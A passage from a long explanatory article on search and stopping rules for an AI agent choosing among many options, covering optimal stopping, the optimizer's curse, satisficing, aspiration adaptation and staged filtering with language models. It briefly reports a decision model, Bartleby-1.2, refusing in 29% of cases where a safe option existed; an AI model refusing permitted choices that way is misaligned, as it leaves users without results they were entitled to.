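| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.0 | 33.4 | 32.8 | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.0 | 55.2 | 54.0 | 6.5 |
| Grok-3-Mini | 89.0 | 95.5 | 94.8 | 5.0 |

The rule cut the number of answers here by 50% to 84% and lowered accuracy by about one point. The loss was sometimes larger on open-ended requests. For example, Qwen2.5-7B's win rate fell from 36.0% to 33.5%.

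These savings look much larger than those of Kalayci and colleagues mainly because the baseline is easier to beat. Wan and colleagues compared their method with always writing 32 answers, which may be far more than a question needs. Kalayci and colleagues compared theirs with the fixed number of answers that gave the same quality, so their 15% to 35% is a better estimate of how much adaptive stopping saves over a well-chosen fixed number.

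Both methods assume that the first few options are a fair sample of the rest. That holds for a model's answers to one question, which are random draws from the same source, but not for the first page of a booking site, which is ranked. If the site puts suitable hotels first, an agent that learns from page one will expect too much from later pages and search for too long. If it puts hotels that pay for placement first, the agent may conclude that the city's hotels are all mediocre and stop too soon. Opening listings in random order would solve this, but the agent would lose whatever useful information the ranking contains.

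### A chooser who fears regret

Someone who doesn't know what is available might also try to limit how much they could regret their choice. Auster and Che (2026), in *Pandora's Box Reopened*, worked out how such a person would search. Regret here is the difference between what the person gets and what they would have got if they had known from the start what every option was worth. The person chooses the search strategy whose worst possible regret is smallest.

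In the main version, each box contains either a prize or nothing, and any pattern of prizes is possible. The worst case is a single prize. Extra prizes would only make it easier for the person to find one, while someone who knew the contents would still go straight to the cheapest box with a prize. The person therefore fears searching in vain, missing the prize by not searching, and searching in the wrong place.

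When all *n* boxes cost the same, finding the single prize takes (*n* + 1)/2 looks on average. If that many looks would cost more than the prize is worth, the person doesn't start. Otherwise they start with a probability of

(*u* − *c*) / (*u* + (*n* − 1)*c*/2)

where *u* is the value of the prize, and once they start they continue until they find it or run out of boxes.

With a prize worth 1 and a cost of 0.02 per hotel, the probability of starting a search is 82% with 20 hotels and about 50% with 98. It is zero with 160, because finding the prize would cost 1.61 on average. Auster and Che show that giving up at once is still the best way to limit regret on such a long list when hotels can be worth anything from 0 to 1. In the first example, with the same hotels and cost, a person who knew that all values were equally common would have searched and come out 0.8 ahead on average.

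Fear of regret may explain choice overload, because to someone who fears regret, an extra hotel is another place where the best one might be. The effect is strongest when the options look alike, since people have no reason to start with any particular one. Auster and Che therefore propose recommending options, or making some easier to inspect than others, to get people searching again.

The prediction depends heavily on how pessimistic the person is. Auster and Che also considered a person who assumes that every hotel has the same, independent chance of being right but doesn't know what that chance is. Longer lists still discourage this person, but far less. With 160 hotels and the same prize and cost, there is an 87% chance that they would open the first listing. The average effect of long lists was close to zero in the experiments that Scheibehenne and colleagues combined, so most people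 probably don't choose in the more pessimistic way.

An agent choosing a hotel for a traveller has little reason to assume the worst case, in which exactly one hotel in 160 is any good. It can draw on general knowledge about hotels, and a city like that would be very unusual. The worst case is more realistic in a search for a discontinued spare part, which perhaps one supplier still has in stock.

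### What if the agent misjudges the hotels?

All of these rules assume that looking at an option reveals its true value. In practice the agent gets only a noisy score, which changes how much another look is worth.

Suppose the hotels' true values follow a normal distribution, and so do the agent's errors. Let *r* be the correlation between score and true value, so 1 means perfect judgment and 0 means guessing. If a hotel's score is two standard deviations above average, its true value will be 2*r* standard deviations above average, on average. An agent that picks the highest score from *N* hotels therefore gets a hotel with an average true value of

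*r* × *m*(*N*)

where *m*(*N*) is the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. This maximum is 1.16 for 5 hotels, 1.87 for 20 and about 2.67 for 160.

As long as *r* stays the same, having more hotels to choose from always helps, though it helps less if the agent judges badly. With *r* at 0.5, the agent's pick is 0.93 standard deviations above average when it chooses from 20 hotels and 1.33 above when it chooses from 160.

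The longer list of 160 hotels is worse than the list of 20 only if it also lowers *r* by more than about 30%, since 1.87 is about 70% of 2.67. For example, a correlation of 0.5 on the short list would have to fall below 0.35 on the long one.

It is hard to tell whether real models lose that much. Their accuracy falls on long lists, but that can happen even when *r* is constant. How the agent reads the list probably matters a lot. If it puts all 160 hotels into one prompt, the other 159 can affect each hotel's score. Scoring each hotel in a separate prompt prevents this, so *r* should stay the same.

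The formula also assumes that very large errors are extremely rare. Suppose the agent judges 99 hotels in 100 perfectly, but the hundredth is an average hotel with fake reviews that give it a higher score than any honestly reviewed hotel. The correlation between score and value could still be above 0.9. With 20 hotels, the chance that none has fake reviews is 82%, and the agent's picks average about 1.53 standard deviations above the mean. With 160 hotels, that chance is 20%, and the average drops to about 0.53. The agent's picks would be best on average with a list of about 22 hotels, even if reading took no effort.

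So a longer list can hurt an agent even if the agent judges each hotel as well as before, provided some of its mistakes are large enough. This may partly explain why the rerankers that Jacob and colleagues tested did worse when given more documents.

When reading about another hotel takes almost no effort, any reason for an agent to stop at 20 has to come from how well it judges them. Improving that judgment can help more than reading about more hotels. An agent that raised the correlation between its estimates and the hotels' true quality from 0.5 to 0.75 would average 1.40 with 20 hotels, slightly better than if it kept the 0.5 correlation and read about all 160.

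### The optimizer's curse

Noise also makes the chosen hotel look better than it is. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that people who pick the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is right on average.

The simplest example in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* has three options that are all worth exactly zero. Each estimate is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option is disappointed by 0.85 on average. The average disappointment grows to 1.54 with ten options and about 2 with 30. Extending the paper's calculation to 160 options gives about 2.67.

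Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that, for options of any value, the agent overrates its choice by zero or more on average. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. The agent therefore overrates its choice by at least as much as it overrates the truly best option, which is zero on average because the estimates are right on average.

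The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ, because the highest estimate is then more likely to belong to the best option. But it is stronger than Smith and Winkler first reported. A reader found a mistake in their simulation, and Smith and Winkler (2007) published corrected figures. When the three true values are spaced one standard deviation of the estimation error apart, the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time, but the average disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first reported. When they are spaced two apart, the chooser picks the best option 92% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.21, four times the original figure.

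Errors that the estimates share do less harm, because the curse comes from errors that differ between options. If the agent overrates or underrates quiet by the same amount at every hotel, the error can't push one hotel ahead of another.

An agent that ignores the curse will also stop at the wrong time. Suppose the agent's errors are as large as the real differences between hotels, which makes *r* about 0.71. Values are measured in standard deviations above the average hotel, and each look subtracts 0.02 from the agent's payoff. The list is long enough not to run out. The table compares three agents that use the reservation value.

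| Agent | Hotels examined, on average | Net payoff it expects | Net payoff it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges perfectly | 21 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| Makes errors and allows for them | 15 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Makes errors and trusts its scores | 28 | 2.55 | 1.00 |

The third agent mistakes its own errors for real differences between hotels, so it overestimates how common outstanding hotels are. It therefore sets its reservation value too high and reads almost twice as many listings as it should. The extra reading leaves the traveller only 0.07 worse off, because it also turns up slightly better hotels. The larger problem is that the agent's expectations are far off. If it tells the traveller how quiet the room will be, the traveller may turn down a good alternative or pay extra for a room that is noisier than the agent said.

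Smith and Winkler recommend treating estimates with "disciplined skepticism" by combining each one with what the chooser would have expected beforehand. In the table, the second agent does this by assuming a hotel is only half as far above average as its score suggests. When all estimates are equally reliable, this changes the winner's expected value but not which option wins.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that the correction can also change the choice when some estimates are more reliable than others. Suppose hotels in the city average 8.0 for quiet. One hotel scores 9.5 from four reviews and another scores 9.0 from 300. If the agent gives the city average the same weight as ten reviews, the first hotel drops to about 8.4 and the second stays near 9.0. The agent should book the second hotel, although the first has the higher raw score.

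The correction is only as good as the prior expectation behind it. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probabilities would come from, and describes an alternative that doesn't need them. The chooser sets a minimum acceptable value, then picks the option whose estimate could be furthest off and still meet it. Suppose the traveller needs at least a 7 for quiet. One hotel has an estimate of 9 with a typical error of 2, and another has 8 with a typical error of 0.5. The first estimate can be too high by one typical error and the hotel will still reach 7, while the second can be too high by two, so the agent would book the second.

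## When is taking the first good-enough option the right rule?

An agent can also use a minimum acceptable value to decide when to stop searching, as in satisficing, where it takes the first option that meets the minimum. With the right minimum, no other rule does better on average, even though an agent booking a hotel this way may miss a better one two listings further on. In many real searches, the agent also doesn't know enough to work out what the best rule would be.

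### Simon's rule

The economist Herbert Simon described the rule of taking the first good-enough option in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). He named it "satisficing" a year later, in an article about how a very simple organism could survive, according to Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs in *Satisficing* (2022). In their summary, a searcher who finds nothing that meets their aspiration level, the standard for "good enough", within a fixed period changes the level and keeps looking.

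Simon's main example is someone selling a house who considers $15,000 acceptable. Accepting $16,000 can be reasonable despite the objection, which Simon raised himself, that any sensible owner would rather have $25,000. The owner may have to answer one offer before the next arrives, or the extra money may matter so little to them that the two prices are nearly as good.

An appendix works out the best acceptance price for each day. The owner should accept any offer above what they could expect to get by waiting. Suppose, for example, that an agent is buying a used car from one of five sellers, who each want an immediate answer, and that each car's value is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. The agent should take the first car only if it is worth at least 0.74. The minimum falls to 0.70, 0.63 and 0.50 for the next three cars, and the agent has to take the fifth whatever its value.

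Those numbers depend on how the values are spread, which Simon doubted that most sellers know. He expected them to start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust, "without ever making probability calculations". Car dealers do much the same. Artinger and colleagues describe a study of online used-car prices, which found that nearly all dealers start high and cut the price at fixed intervals until the car sells. Two nearly identical cars at one dealership can have different prices because one has been there longer.

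Simon's reasons for accepting a good-enough option included the difficulty of weighing different goals against each other, as well as lack of information. Someone comparing jobs by salary, climate and prestige may have no common scale for them, but can still set a minimum for each. The traveller can likewise set limits on price, walking time and noise without deciding how many minutes of walking a quiet night is worth.

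Another reason for the rule was that it reduces computation. Simon estimated that 16 moves in the middle of a chess game could be played in about 10^24 different ways. By looking for a clearly good move instead of the best one, he had to examine fewer than 100 sequences of moves in each of two test positions. A list of 160 hotels is tiny by comparison, but a trip with 20 possible flights, 160 hotels and 30 onward trains can be put together in 96,000 ways.

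Simon also expected the aspiration level to change with experience, rising when acceptable options are easy to find and falling when they are hard to find. He called this a "vague principle" and did not say how fast the level should change.

### What a badly chosen level costs

If the agent knows how values are distributed and how much each look reduces its payoff, it can set its aspiration level at the reservation value, which makes satisficing the same procedure as optimal stopping. The table uses the earlier example, in which hotel values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and each listing viewed reduces the payoff by 0.02. The net payoffs are for a list that never runs out.

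| Aspiration level | Listings examined, on average | Net payoff | Chance that none of ten hotels qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.710 | 0.1% |
| 0.65 | 2.9 | 0.768 | 1.3% |
| 0.80 (the reservation value) | 5.0 | 0.800 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 20.0 | 0.575 | 60% |

Setting the good-enough level 0.15 too high loses over 0.22, compared with 0.03 for setting it 0.15 too low, because the agent opens 20 listings to find a hotel that is only slightly better. An agent that is unsure of the right level should therefore lean towards a low one, at least when checking each option takes a lot of effort.

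When reading a listing takes little effort, an agent that sets a low level for "good enough" misses better options. If each listing it reads lowers the agent's score by 0.0002, keeping a human shopper's level of 0.8 would give it an average score of about 0.90, while a higher level could give it 0.98.

Artinger and colleagues argue that satisficing can do better than more complicated methods when the chooser doesn't know all the options or their possible consequences. Estimating a complicated model from little data introduces errors that a simple rule avoids. But most of their evidence is about prediction. In 60 data sets, for example, the time since the last event predicted whether it would happen again better than machine-learning methods did. These results make it plausible that a simple stopping rule would do well in an unfamiliar city, but they are not a test of such a rule.

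### When nothing is good enough

Simon acknowledged that his basic procedure does not guarantee that an acceptable option exists, so the agent needs a fallback.

If no hotel meets the acceptance level and the agent can go back to earlier ones, the simplest fallback is to choose the best hotel seen. With ten hotels and this fallback, the net payoff is 0.79 for a level of 0.8 and 0.75 for a level of 0.95, so setting the level too high lowers the payoff only slightly. If the agent gives up instead, and the traveller gets nothing of value, the net payoff is 0.71 for a level of 0.8 and 0.23 for a level of 0.95.

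The agent could also look for more options. Simon thought that persistent searchers would widen their search, while less persistent ones would lower their standards. When he gave students and friends a problem where one choice could bring a large profit or ruin, they tried to invent safer alternatives that the problem didn't allow. An agent looking for a hotel might try another booking site or search near the next station on the line.

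The percentages in the table assume that the hotels' values are independent of each other. During a trade fair, every hotel in the city may cost over 150, and an agent using a level suited to ordinary weekends could read all 160 listings without finding one it accepts. If several listings in a row fail, the agent has reason to check whether its level is realistic.

An unattainable level does more lasting damage when an agent makes the same choice again and again, such as booking a weekly hotel for a sales representative. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, studied this with a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly picks among options with unknown success rates and learns from each result. Their agent gives each option the score

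share of past choices × (average result − aspiration level)

and picks the option with the highest score. If an option beats the level, its score is positive, and the agent tends to stay with it. If every option falls short, all the scores are negative, and a rarely chosen option can have the highest score simply because its share is small. The agent then keeps switching.

Suppose three hotels satisfy the sales representative on 90%, 50% and 20% of stays, and the agent demands 100%. Under this rule, each hotel's share of stays settles in inverse proportion to its rate of unsatisfactory stays. The best hotel gets about 75% of stays and the other two get about 15% and 9%, and further stays don't improve this split.

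Shinriki and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with eight options and an aspiration level of 100%. The agent never settled on an option, and its total loss compared with always choosing the best one grew linearly. In simulations where the agent lowered its aspiration level in response to its results, it lost much less, but the researchers have no proof that this adjustment always works.

If the threshold for "good enough" lies between the success rates of the best and second-best options, only the best option meets it, and satisficing is the same as optimizing. An earlier proof shows that the total loss then stays below a fixed limit. But to set the threshold there, the agent has to know roughly how good the two best options are, which it is still trying to find out.

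### Several standards at once

Every extra standard makes it more likely that nothing will qualify. Suppose half the hotels are under 150, a third are within ten minutes of the station, a fifth are quiet, and these features are unrelated. One hotel in 30 then meets all three standards. The full list of 160 almost certainly contains one, but there is a 43% chance that the first page of 25 has none. That chance is higher if streets near the station are louder.

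The economist Reinhard Selten developed aspiration adaptation theory for such cases, first with Heinz Sauermann in 1962 and later alone. The theory gives each goal its own aspiration level and ranks the goals by urgency. If the current levels are attainable, the chooser raises the most urgent one that can go up. If they are not, the chooser lowers the level of a goal picked out for concessions. The process ends when no level can rise further.

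For the hotel, suppose the price limit is fixed, quiet is the most urgent goal and the agent can compromise on the walk. It first looks for a hotel with at most one noise complaint in the last twenty reviews and at most a ten-minute walk, and finds none. It raises the walk limit to twelve minutes, and two hotels qualify. It then tightens the noise standard to no complaints, and one of them still qualifies. Lowering the walk limit to eleven minutes would exclude that hotel, so the agent books it.

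The agent never has to decide how many extra minutes of walking one fewer complaint is worth, though the ranking and the size of each step partly determine this. It needs to know which combinations of complaints and walking time are available, so it has to examine more hotels than someone who stops at the first acceptable one. It also needs a limit on its concessions, or it may choose a silent hotel an hour's walk away.

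*Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) describes Bartleby-1.2, a small decision model for computer security with such limits built in. It can raise a standard, hold it, lower one chosen goal or refuse every option if they all break a limit. The researchers, most of whom work for the company behind the model, also explain why a model needs the user's priorities as input. If it is trained on choices by people with different priorities, but the training data doesn't record those priorities, the best it can do is predict the average. If half of travellers would choose the quiet hotel and half the close one, it gives each a probability of 50%, which doesn't help either kind of traveller.

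The tests don't show that Selten's procedure is the best way to supply those priorities. Bartleby-1.2 got 83% of cases right on one test and 81.5% on another, while the same small model with the priorities written into its prompt got 78% and 85.5%. Bartleby-1.2 refused in all 80 cases where every option was bad, but so did a plain version with an added "none of these" option. Bartleby-1.2 also refused in 29% of the cases that had a safe option, compared with 12.5% for the plain version.

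### How people program a search

People who write search programs often combine a standard for accepting an option with a fallback. *Modeling Agents through Bounded Rationality Theories* (Rosenfeld and Kraus, 2009) examines 98 programs by computer science students, 41 of which shopped for a television. Prices averaged 1,000 with a standard deviation of 200, and each store visit cost 15. The best strategy is to buy at the first price of 789 or less, which also makes the average total cost about 789.

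None of the students used that exact rule. About six used only a price limit, and some came close with limits such as 800. Five visited a fixed number of stores and bought from the cheapest. The other 30 or so set a price limit and, if no television met it after a certain number of stores, bought the cheapest one they had seen.

The programs' average total cost was about 830, or 5% above the optimum. Students asked to write their best program did no better, within the margin of error, than students who tried to copy their own shopping habits. Always visiting seven stores and buying from the cheapest would have cost about 835, so the average program gained almost nothing from its stopping rule.

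Most of the loss probably came from poor choices of the price limit and the maximum number of stores, not from the combined rule itself. With a limit of 800 and a maximum of ten stores, the rule costs about 801 on average. A slightly wrong price limit does little harm on its own. If there are always more stores to visit, using a limit of 800 instead of the perfect one raises the cost by less than one unit.

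The other 57 programs set the price and quality of a company's product over 50 periods. None used the optimal method, and on average they earned about a third less than it would have. Rosenfeld and Kraus classified about 44 of them as using elements of Selten's theory, usually because the programs set the price before the quality. Adding the 30 television programs brings the total to about three quarters of the 98.

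That figure overstates the support for Selten. In about half of the 44, the program searched for one value and set the other by a fixed formula, which Rosenfeld and Kraus call "trivial". Without those, the share falls to just over half. Selten also designed the theory for goals that people can't compare, but everything in the television problem is a cost in the same units. Buying the cheapest set after ten stores may be what any shopper does when time runs out.

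### People who stop when satisfied

*Search and Satisficing* (Caplin, Dean and Martin, 2011) provides better evidence that people satisfice. New York University students chose among 10, 20 or 40 sums of money, each written in words as an arithmetic problem, much like the task in the later experiment on choice overload. With no time limit, the students missed the best option 38% of the time and gave up an average of $3.12 a round. They missed it 7% of the time with ten easy sums and 65% with 40 hard ones.

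To follow the search as it happened, the researchers ran a version in which 76 students could change their selection at any time. The computer paid them for whichever option was selected at a randomly chosen moment, so they had a reason to keep their best find selected. They nearly always switched to something more valuable, as people would if they worked out one sum at a time. Most stopped early only when they had found an option above a certain value.

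That value was higher for longer lists. Under the reservation-value formula it should have stayed the same, since the length of the list doesn't affect whether one more look is worthwhile. The students also seem not to have lowered their standards during a round, although the random payment moment usually came early and made further search steadily less useful. Caplin and colleagues take this as a sign that the students were using a rule of thumb instead of calculating the best strategy for each task.

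Enough records of an agent's searches can help distinguish satisficing from first-proposal bias, which is taking whatever comes first. *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data* (Dean, 2017) lists two predictions for a satisficer. It should choose the last option it examined, unless it has examined them all, and it should be more likely to stop the better its best option so far is. An agent with first-proposal bias would also choose the last option it saw, but it would stop just as readily after a bad one.

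### Whoever orders the list

The main objection to satisficing is that the order of the list can decide the outcome. With values spread evenly and a level of 0.8, about 32 of the 160 hotels are acceptable, and the agent books whichever of them comes first. If the site puts an acceptable hotel that pays a high commission at the top, every agent with the same level will book it.

People have this problem too. Caplin and colleagues found that people who searched the screen from top to bottom did poorly when the good options were at the bottom. In an eye-tracking experiment by Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011), people under time pressure were good at picking the best of the items they had seen, but they looked at some parts of the screen more than others, which biased their choices.

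An aspiration level of 0.8 limits how much the site can harm the traveller through the order of its hotels. The site can determine which acceptable hotel the agent picks, but the agent will still reject any hotel worth less than 0.8. If the order were random, the agent's choice would be worth 0.9 on average, so the worst possible order lowers that value by about 0.1. Raising the level when many hotels qualify, as Simon suggested, reduces the site's influence further.

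This protection depends on the agent judging each hotel correctly. If one hotel in five is quiet and the agent is right about noise 80% of the time, only half of the hotels that pass its check are quiet. A site or hotel owner that knows what the agent looks for could place the noisy hotels that pass ahead of the quiet ones.

A second check helps. If it is also right 80% of the time and its errors are independent of the first check's errors, 80% of the hotels that pass both are quiet. The agent needs the second check only for hotels that pass the first, so it could be slow, such as a phone call. People seem to do something similar. Artinger and colleagues describe an eye-tracking study in which instant-noodle shoppers who found a product that met all their standards gathered more information about it before they stopped searching.

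The agent could also shuffle the listings before reading them. Each acceptable hotel then has the same chance of being the first acceptable one the agent reads, and a hotel gains nothing by paying for a higher position. But the agent has to fetch the whole list before shuffling, because if it shuffles only the first page, the site still determines which 25 hotels the agent considers.

Sorting by something the traveller cares about is often better. If the agent sorts by price, lowest first, the first hotel that meets the other standards is also the cheapest that does, so the agent doesn't have to read about the more expensive ones. This works for price and distance, which the agent can compare before it opens the listings. But it can't sort by how quiet the hotels are without first reading the reviews, which is most of the work that satisficing was supposed to save.

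### Better jobs, less satisfaction

Psychologists also use "satisficer" for a person who is content with a good-enough option, and "maximizer" for one who seeks the best. In *Maximizing Versus Satisficing*, Schwartz, Ward and colleagues developed a questionnaire to measure the difference. Across seven samples, people who scored higher on maximizing tended to be less happy and have more regrets.

Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz, in *Doing Better but Feeling Worse* (2006), followed students from 11 American colleges and universities as they looked for jobs. In November 2001, 548 students answered the first survey, which included a version of the maximizing scale. They rated statements such as one about often checking other radio stations in case something better is on. By the following May, the half with higher maximizing scores had found jobs that paid an average of $44,515, 20% more than the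 $37,085 average for the other half.

The better-paid half were less satisfied with the jobs they had accepted, scoring 7.02 on a 9-point scale compared with 7.58 for the other half. They also felt more stressed, anxious and pessimistic throughout the search. The difference in satisfaction remained among people with similar salaries. The researchers could explain it statistically by how much people fantasized about jobs they weren't pursuing and how much they wished they had pursued more options.

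These results do not show that searching longer raises pay or makes people unhappy. The researchers controlled for grades, subject and university rank, but ambitious people may both score higher on the questionnaire and negotiate harder. The numbers of interviews and job offers did not explain the gap in pay. The salary figures cover fewer than half of the original students. One questionnaire item is about whether people have trouble finding clothes they really love, so a high score may partly measure how hard someone is to please.

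If a long search produces better results but makes people unhappy because they think about the other options, an agent could provide the better results without the unhappiness. It could read all 160 listings and show the traveller only the hotel it chose.

A traveller who lets an agent do the search can still wonder about the alternatives. A maximizer can imagine a better hotel without seeing a list, and may trust a single recommendation less because the search was hidden. Showing the runners-up could reassure them or give them a specific hotel to regret not booking. How the agent describes its choice may also matter. Telling the traveller "this meets all your limits" encourages them to compare the room with what they asked for, while "this is the best of 160" encourages them to compare it with 159 other rooms and is more likely to be an overclaim. Researchers could test this by having an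 agent book the same hotel for everyone and varying only what it tells them about the search.

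## Does narrowing a list in stages beat comparing everything at once?

Unlike satisficing, staged filtering gives every hotel on the list at least a brief check. People often choose this way too.

### How people shorten a list

In 1972 the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a theory of choice called elimination by aspects. An aspect is something an option either has or lacks, such as a courtyard room or a price under 150. Kohli and Jedidi (2015) describe the procedure in *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects*. The chooser gives each aspect a weight, picks one at random with a probability proportional to its weight, and eliminates every option that lacks it. The chooser repeats this, ignoring aspects that all or none of the remaining options have, until one option is left.

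Suppose the traveller gives a weight of 5 to a price under 150, 3 to a short walk and 2 to quiet, and three hotels each have two of these aspects.

| Hotel | Under 150 | Short walk | Quiet | Chance that the traveller picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no | 51% |
| B | no (151) | yes | yes | 16% |
| C | yes | no | yes | 33% |

Price has half the total weight, so there is a 50% chance that the traveller considers it first and eliminates hotel B. Hotel B wins only if price comes last. In Tversky's view, the order of the aspects is fixed at any given moment but changes with the person's state of mind, so the same traveller might book different hotels on different days.

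A simpler version always starts with the most important aspect. Thaler and Sunstein, in *Nudge*, describe someone who first requires a commute of no more than thirty minutes, then rent of no more than $1,500, then at least two bedrooms. Once the list is short, this person may stop eliminating and weigh the remaining options' strengths and weaknesses against each other.

Marketing researchers call this two-step process consider-then-choose. People use simple rules to form a small consideration set, then compare only the options in it. The people who chose CDs in Berlin and Bloomington did something similar, seriously considering only five to eight out of 30. Hauser argues in *Consideration-set heuristics* that the process is rational when there are many products to screen or many features to evaluate.

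The earlier formula for noisy estimates helps show why. Suppose that skimming a listing gives an estimate that correlates 0.5 with the hotel's true value, and that close reading reveals the true value exactly. An agent that only skims all 160 listings picks a hotel 1.33 standard deviations above average, and one that reads them all closely gets 2.67. An agent that skims them all and then closely reads the ten most promising gets about 2.3, which is most of the benefit for a sixteenth of the close reading. If it closely reads only three, it gets about 1.9, so a first round based on skimming shouldn't cut the list too far.

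### What a cut-off throws away

The simplest filter for an agent is ordinary code that deletes every listing priced at 150 or more, then every listing too far from the station. This needs no calls to a language model, and the order of the listings can't affect the result. If half the hotels are cheap enough and a third of those are close enough, about 27 of the 160 remain for the model to judge on noise.

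However, the code treats a hotel at 151 like one at 400. If the hotel at 151 is quiet, two minutes from the station and better than every other hotel except on price, the agent will still delete it without reading its reviews. The traveller said "under 150", and an employer might refuse to pay more, so the agent shouldn't just book it. But it could keep hotels up to 165 in the first round and mention one if it is much better than anything within the limit.

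Filters can also go wrong when data is missing. If a listing has no distance field, the code has to either keep the listing or delete it, and a programmer who never thought about missing fields may have accidentally written code that deletes it.

Cut-offs are riskier for qualities that the agent has to infer. If a model is right about noise 80% of the time, a filter based on its judgment deletes one quiet hotel in five. Even three filters that each keep the best hotel 95% of the time will together keep it only 86% of the time, if their errors are independent. Strict cut-offs therefore make sense for price and distance, but noise is better left for a later round in which the agent reads more about each hotel.

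### Groups, knockouts and shuffled lists

After the code has applied the exact rules, the agent still has to compare the remaining options. It can do this in several ways without putting them all into one prompt.

With grouping, the agent splits the list into groups of, say, five and asks the model to pick one option from each. The winners form a new, shorter list, and the agent repeats the process until one option remains. A list of 160 shrinks to 32, then 7, then 2, then 1. This takes 32 + 7 + 2 + 1 = 42 calls to the model.

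A pairwise knockout is the same procedure with groups of two, like a tennis tournament. Reducing 160 options to one takes 159 comparisons, because each comparison eliminates one. The agent can ask about each pair several times and go with the majority answer.

With shuffling, the model reads the whole list several times, each time in a different random order, and picks an option each time. In the version Lin and colleagues tested, the different picks then go into one final comparison, unless the model picked the same option every time.

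This final comparison has an advantage over a simple vote. In a vote, two excellent and almost identical hotels may split the votes and lose to a worse one, but an option needs only one pick to reach the final comparison.

The table shows how much work each method takes with 160 options. The number of descriptions the model reads is often a better guide to compute use than the number of calls.

| Method | Calls to the model | Descriptions read |
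|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 1 | 160 |
| Groups of 5 | 42 | 201 |
| Groups of 20 | 9 | 168 |
| Pairwise knockout, one comparison per pair | 159 | 318 |
| Five shuffled lists, then a final comparison | up to 6 | up to 805 |

Grouping therefore involves only slightly more reading than a single pass, although each call also has to repeat the question and any other instructions.

### What grouping and shuffling gained

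Lin and colleagues report gains of roughly 20 percentage points from each method with 160 options, on both HotpotQA and diagnosis. They give more detailed results for Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA.

| Method | Accuracy | Average calls | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 57.5% | 1 | 2.46 |
| Grouping | 71.0% | 42 | 6.04 |
| Shuffling | 76.5% | 5.76 | 8.74 |

In this test, grouping gained 13.5 points, compared with 19 for shuffling. Grouping made seven times as many calls (42, which is consistent with groups of five), but it was faster because the software could process many small groups at once.

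The gain from shuffling is uncertain. Lin and colleagues repeated the method on the same task with five different sets of random orders, to check that their result didn't depend on a lucky shuffle. The five runs agreed closely, but their average accuracy was 54.4%, lower than the single-pass result in the table. The researchers don't explain the discrepancy.

Both methods also helped the smaller Phi-4-mini and the larger Qwen3-30B. In the final comparison, the right answer had a clearer lead over the best wrong one than in a single pass, and the model favored early options less. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy but did little to widen that lead or reduce the preference for early options.

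The two methods fail in different ways. Under grouping, a single loss eliminates the right answer, and it reached the final round less often as lists grew. Shuffling gives the right answer several chances to reach the final, but on long lists it more often faces other candidates there, so the result depends on the last comparison. Adding more shuffles did not consistently help with long lists and sometimes lowered accuracy slightly, perhaps because each extra shuffle can add another plausible wrong answer to the final.

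### Why later rounds are harder

A rough calculation suggests that grouping should have done even better. In the earlier test with 1,000 questions, Llama-3.1-8B was right 95.3% of the time with five options. If the right answer had that same 95.3% chance of surviving each of the four rounds, it would be the final choice 0.953^4, or 82%, of the time.

The measured figure was 71%. Part of the gap may come from the questions, since the model's single-pass score was also lower on this set (57.5%, compared with 62.2% in the earlier test). But the calculation also assumes that every round is equally difficult. In the first round, the right answer is compared with four ordinary wrong answers. In the second, it is compared with the winners of other groups, which are harder to reject because the model has already picked them over other answers. If the first round kept the right answer 95.3% of the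 time, the other three must have kept it only about 91% of the time on average.

The calculation also assumes that the rounds are independent, which could make it too pessimistic. Suppose the model always answers nine questions in ten correctly and has a 53% chance of getting the tenth right in each round. It is still right 95.3% of the time in the first round, but the right answer survives all four rounds 91% of the time rather than 82%, because the errors are concentrated in the same few questions. The measured result was below 82%, so the harder rivals probably had a larger effect than the dependence between rounds.

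Larger groups reduce the number of rounds. With groups of 20, the right answer has to win only twice, so a survival rate of 91% per round would be enough to reach the same 82%. Lin and colleagues found that groups of 10 or 20 were consistently more accurate than smaller ones. Using groups of 20 would also take only nine calls instead of 42.

### Why comparing pairs did not stop the decline

Lin and colleagues tried several methods that did not stop the decline, including pairwise comparison, though comparing two options at a time might seem best if smaller comparisons are easier.

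This is consistent with the gains from grouping. Accuracy with grouping also fell as lists grew, but more slowly than with a single pass, so grouping's advantage was largest on long lists. Pairwise comparison may also have scored higher than a single pass at some list lengths, even though its accuracy fell too.

Pairs also need the most rounds. In a knockout with 160 options, the right answer may have to win eight times. Each round adds risk because some errors, such as misreading the question, probably have little to do with how many options the model sees. If such errors eliminate the right answer in 3% of decisions, it loses about 22% of the time over eight rounds and 6% over two. The extra rounds would be no problem if the only risk were an independent chance of preferring each particular rival, since the right answer would face at most eight rivals instead of 159. Lin and colleagues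 also suggest that very small groups give the model too little variety to judge well.

However, the comparison with grouping is not exact, because the pairwise method may not have been a knockout. The researchers say only that they showed the model two options at a time and combined the results.

Das (2026), in *Pairwise Beats All-at-Once*, argues that shoppers would choose better if websites showed them products in pairs. The paper contains no experiment. Its mathematical model compares one choice among three products with two choices between pairs. If people pick the best of three with probability *r* and the better of two with probability *q*, pairs give better results when *q*² is greater than *r*. For example, if people find the best of three products 70% of the time, they must choose correctly within pairs more than about 84% of the time for pairs to be better.

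An experiment would have to test whether real shoppers meet that condition. In Das's example, the best drink wins 81% of the time when drinks are shown in pairs and 60% when all three are shown at once, but these figures depend on made-up probabilities of noticing each drink. Under the same model, if people noticed each drink equally often in both formats, the best one would win more often when all three were shown at once.

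### Keeping a running favourite

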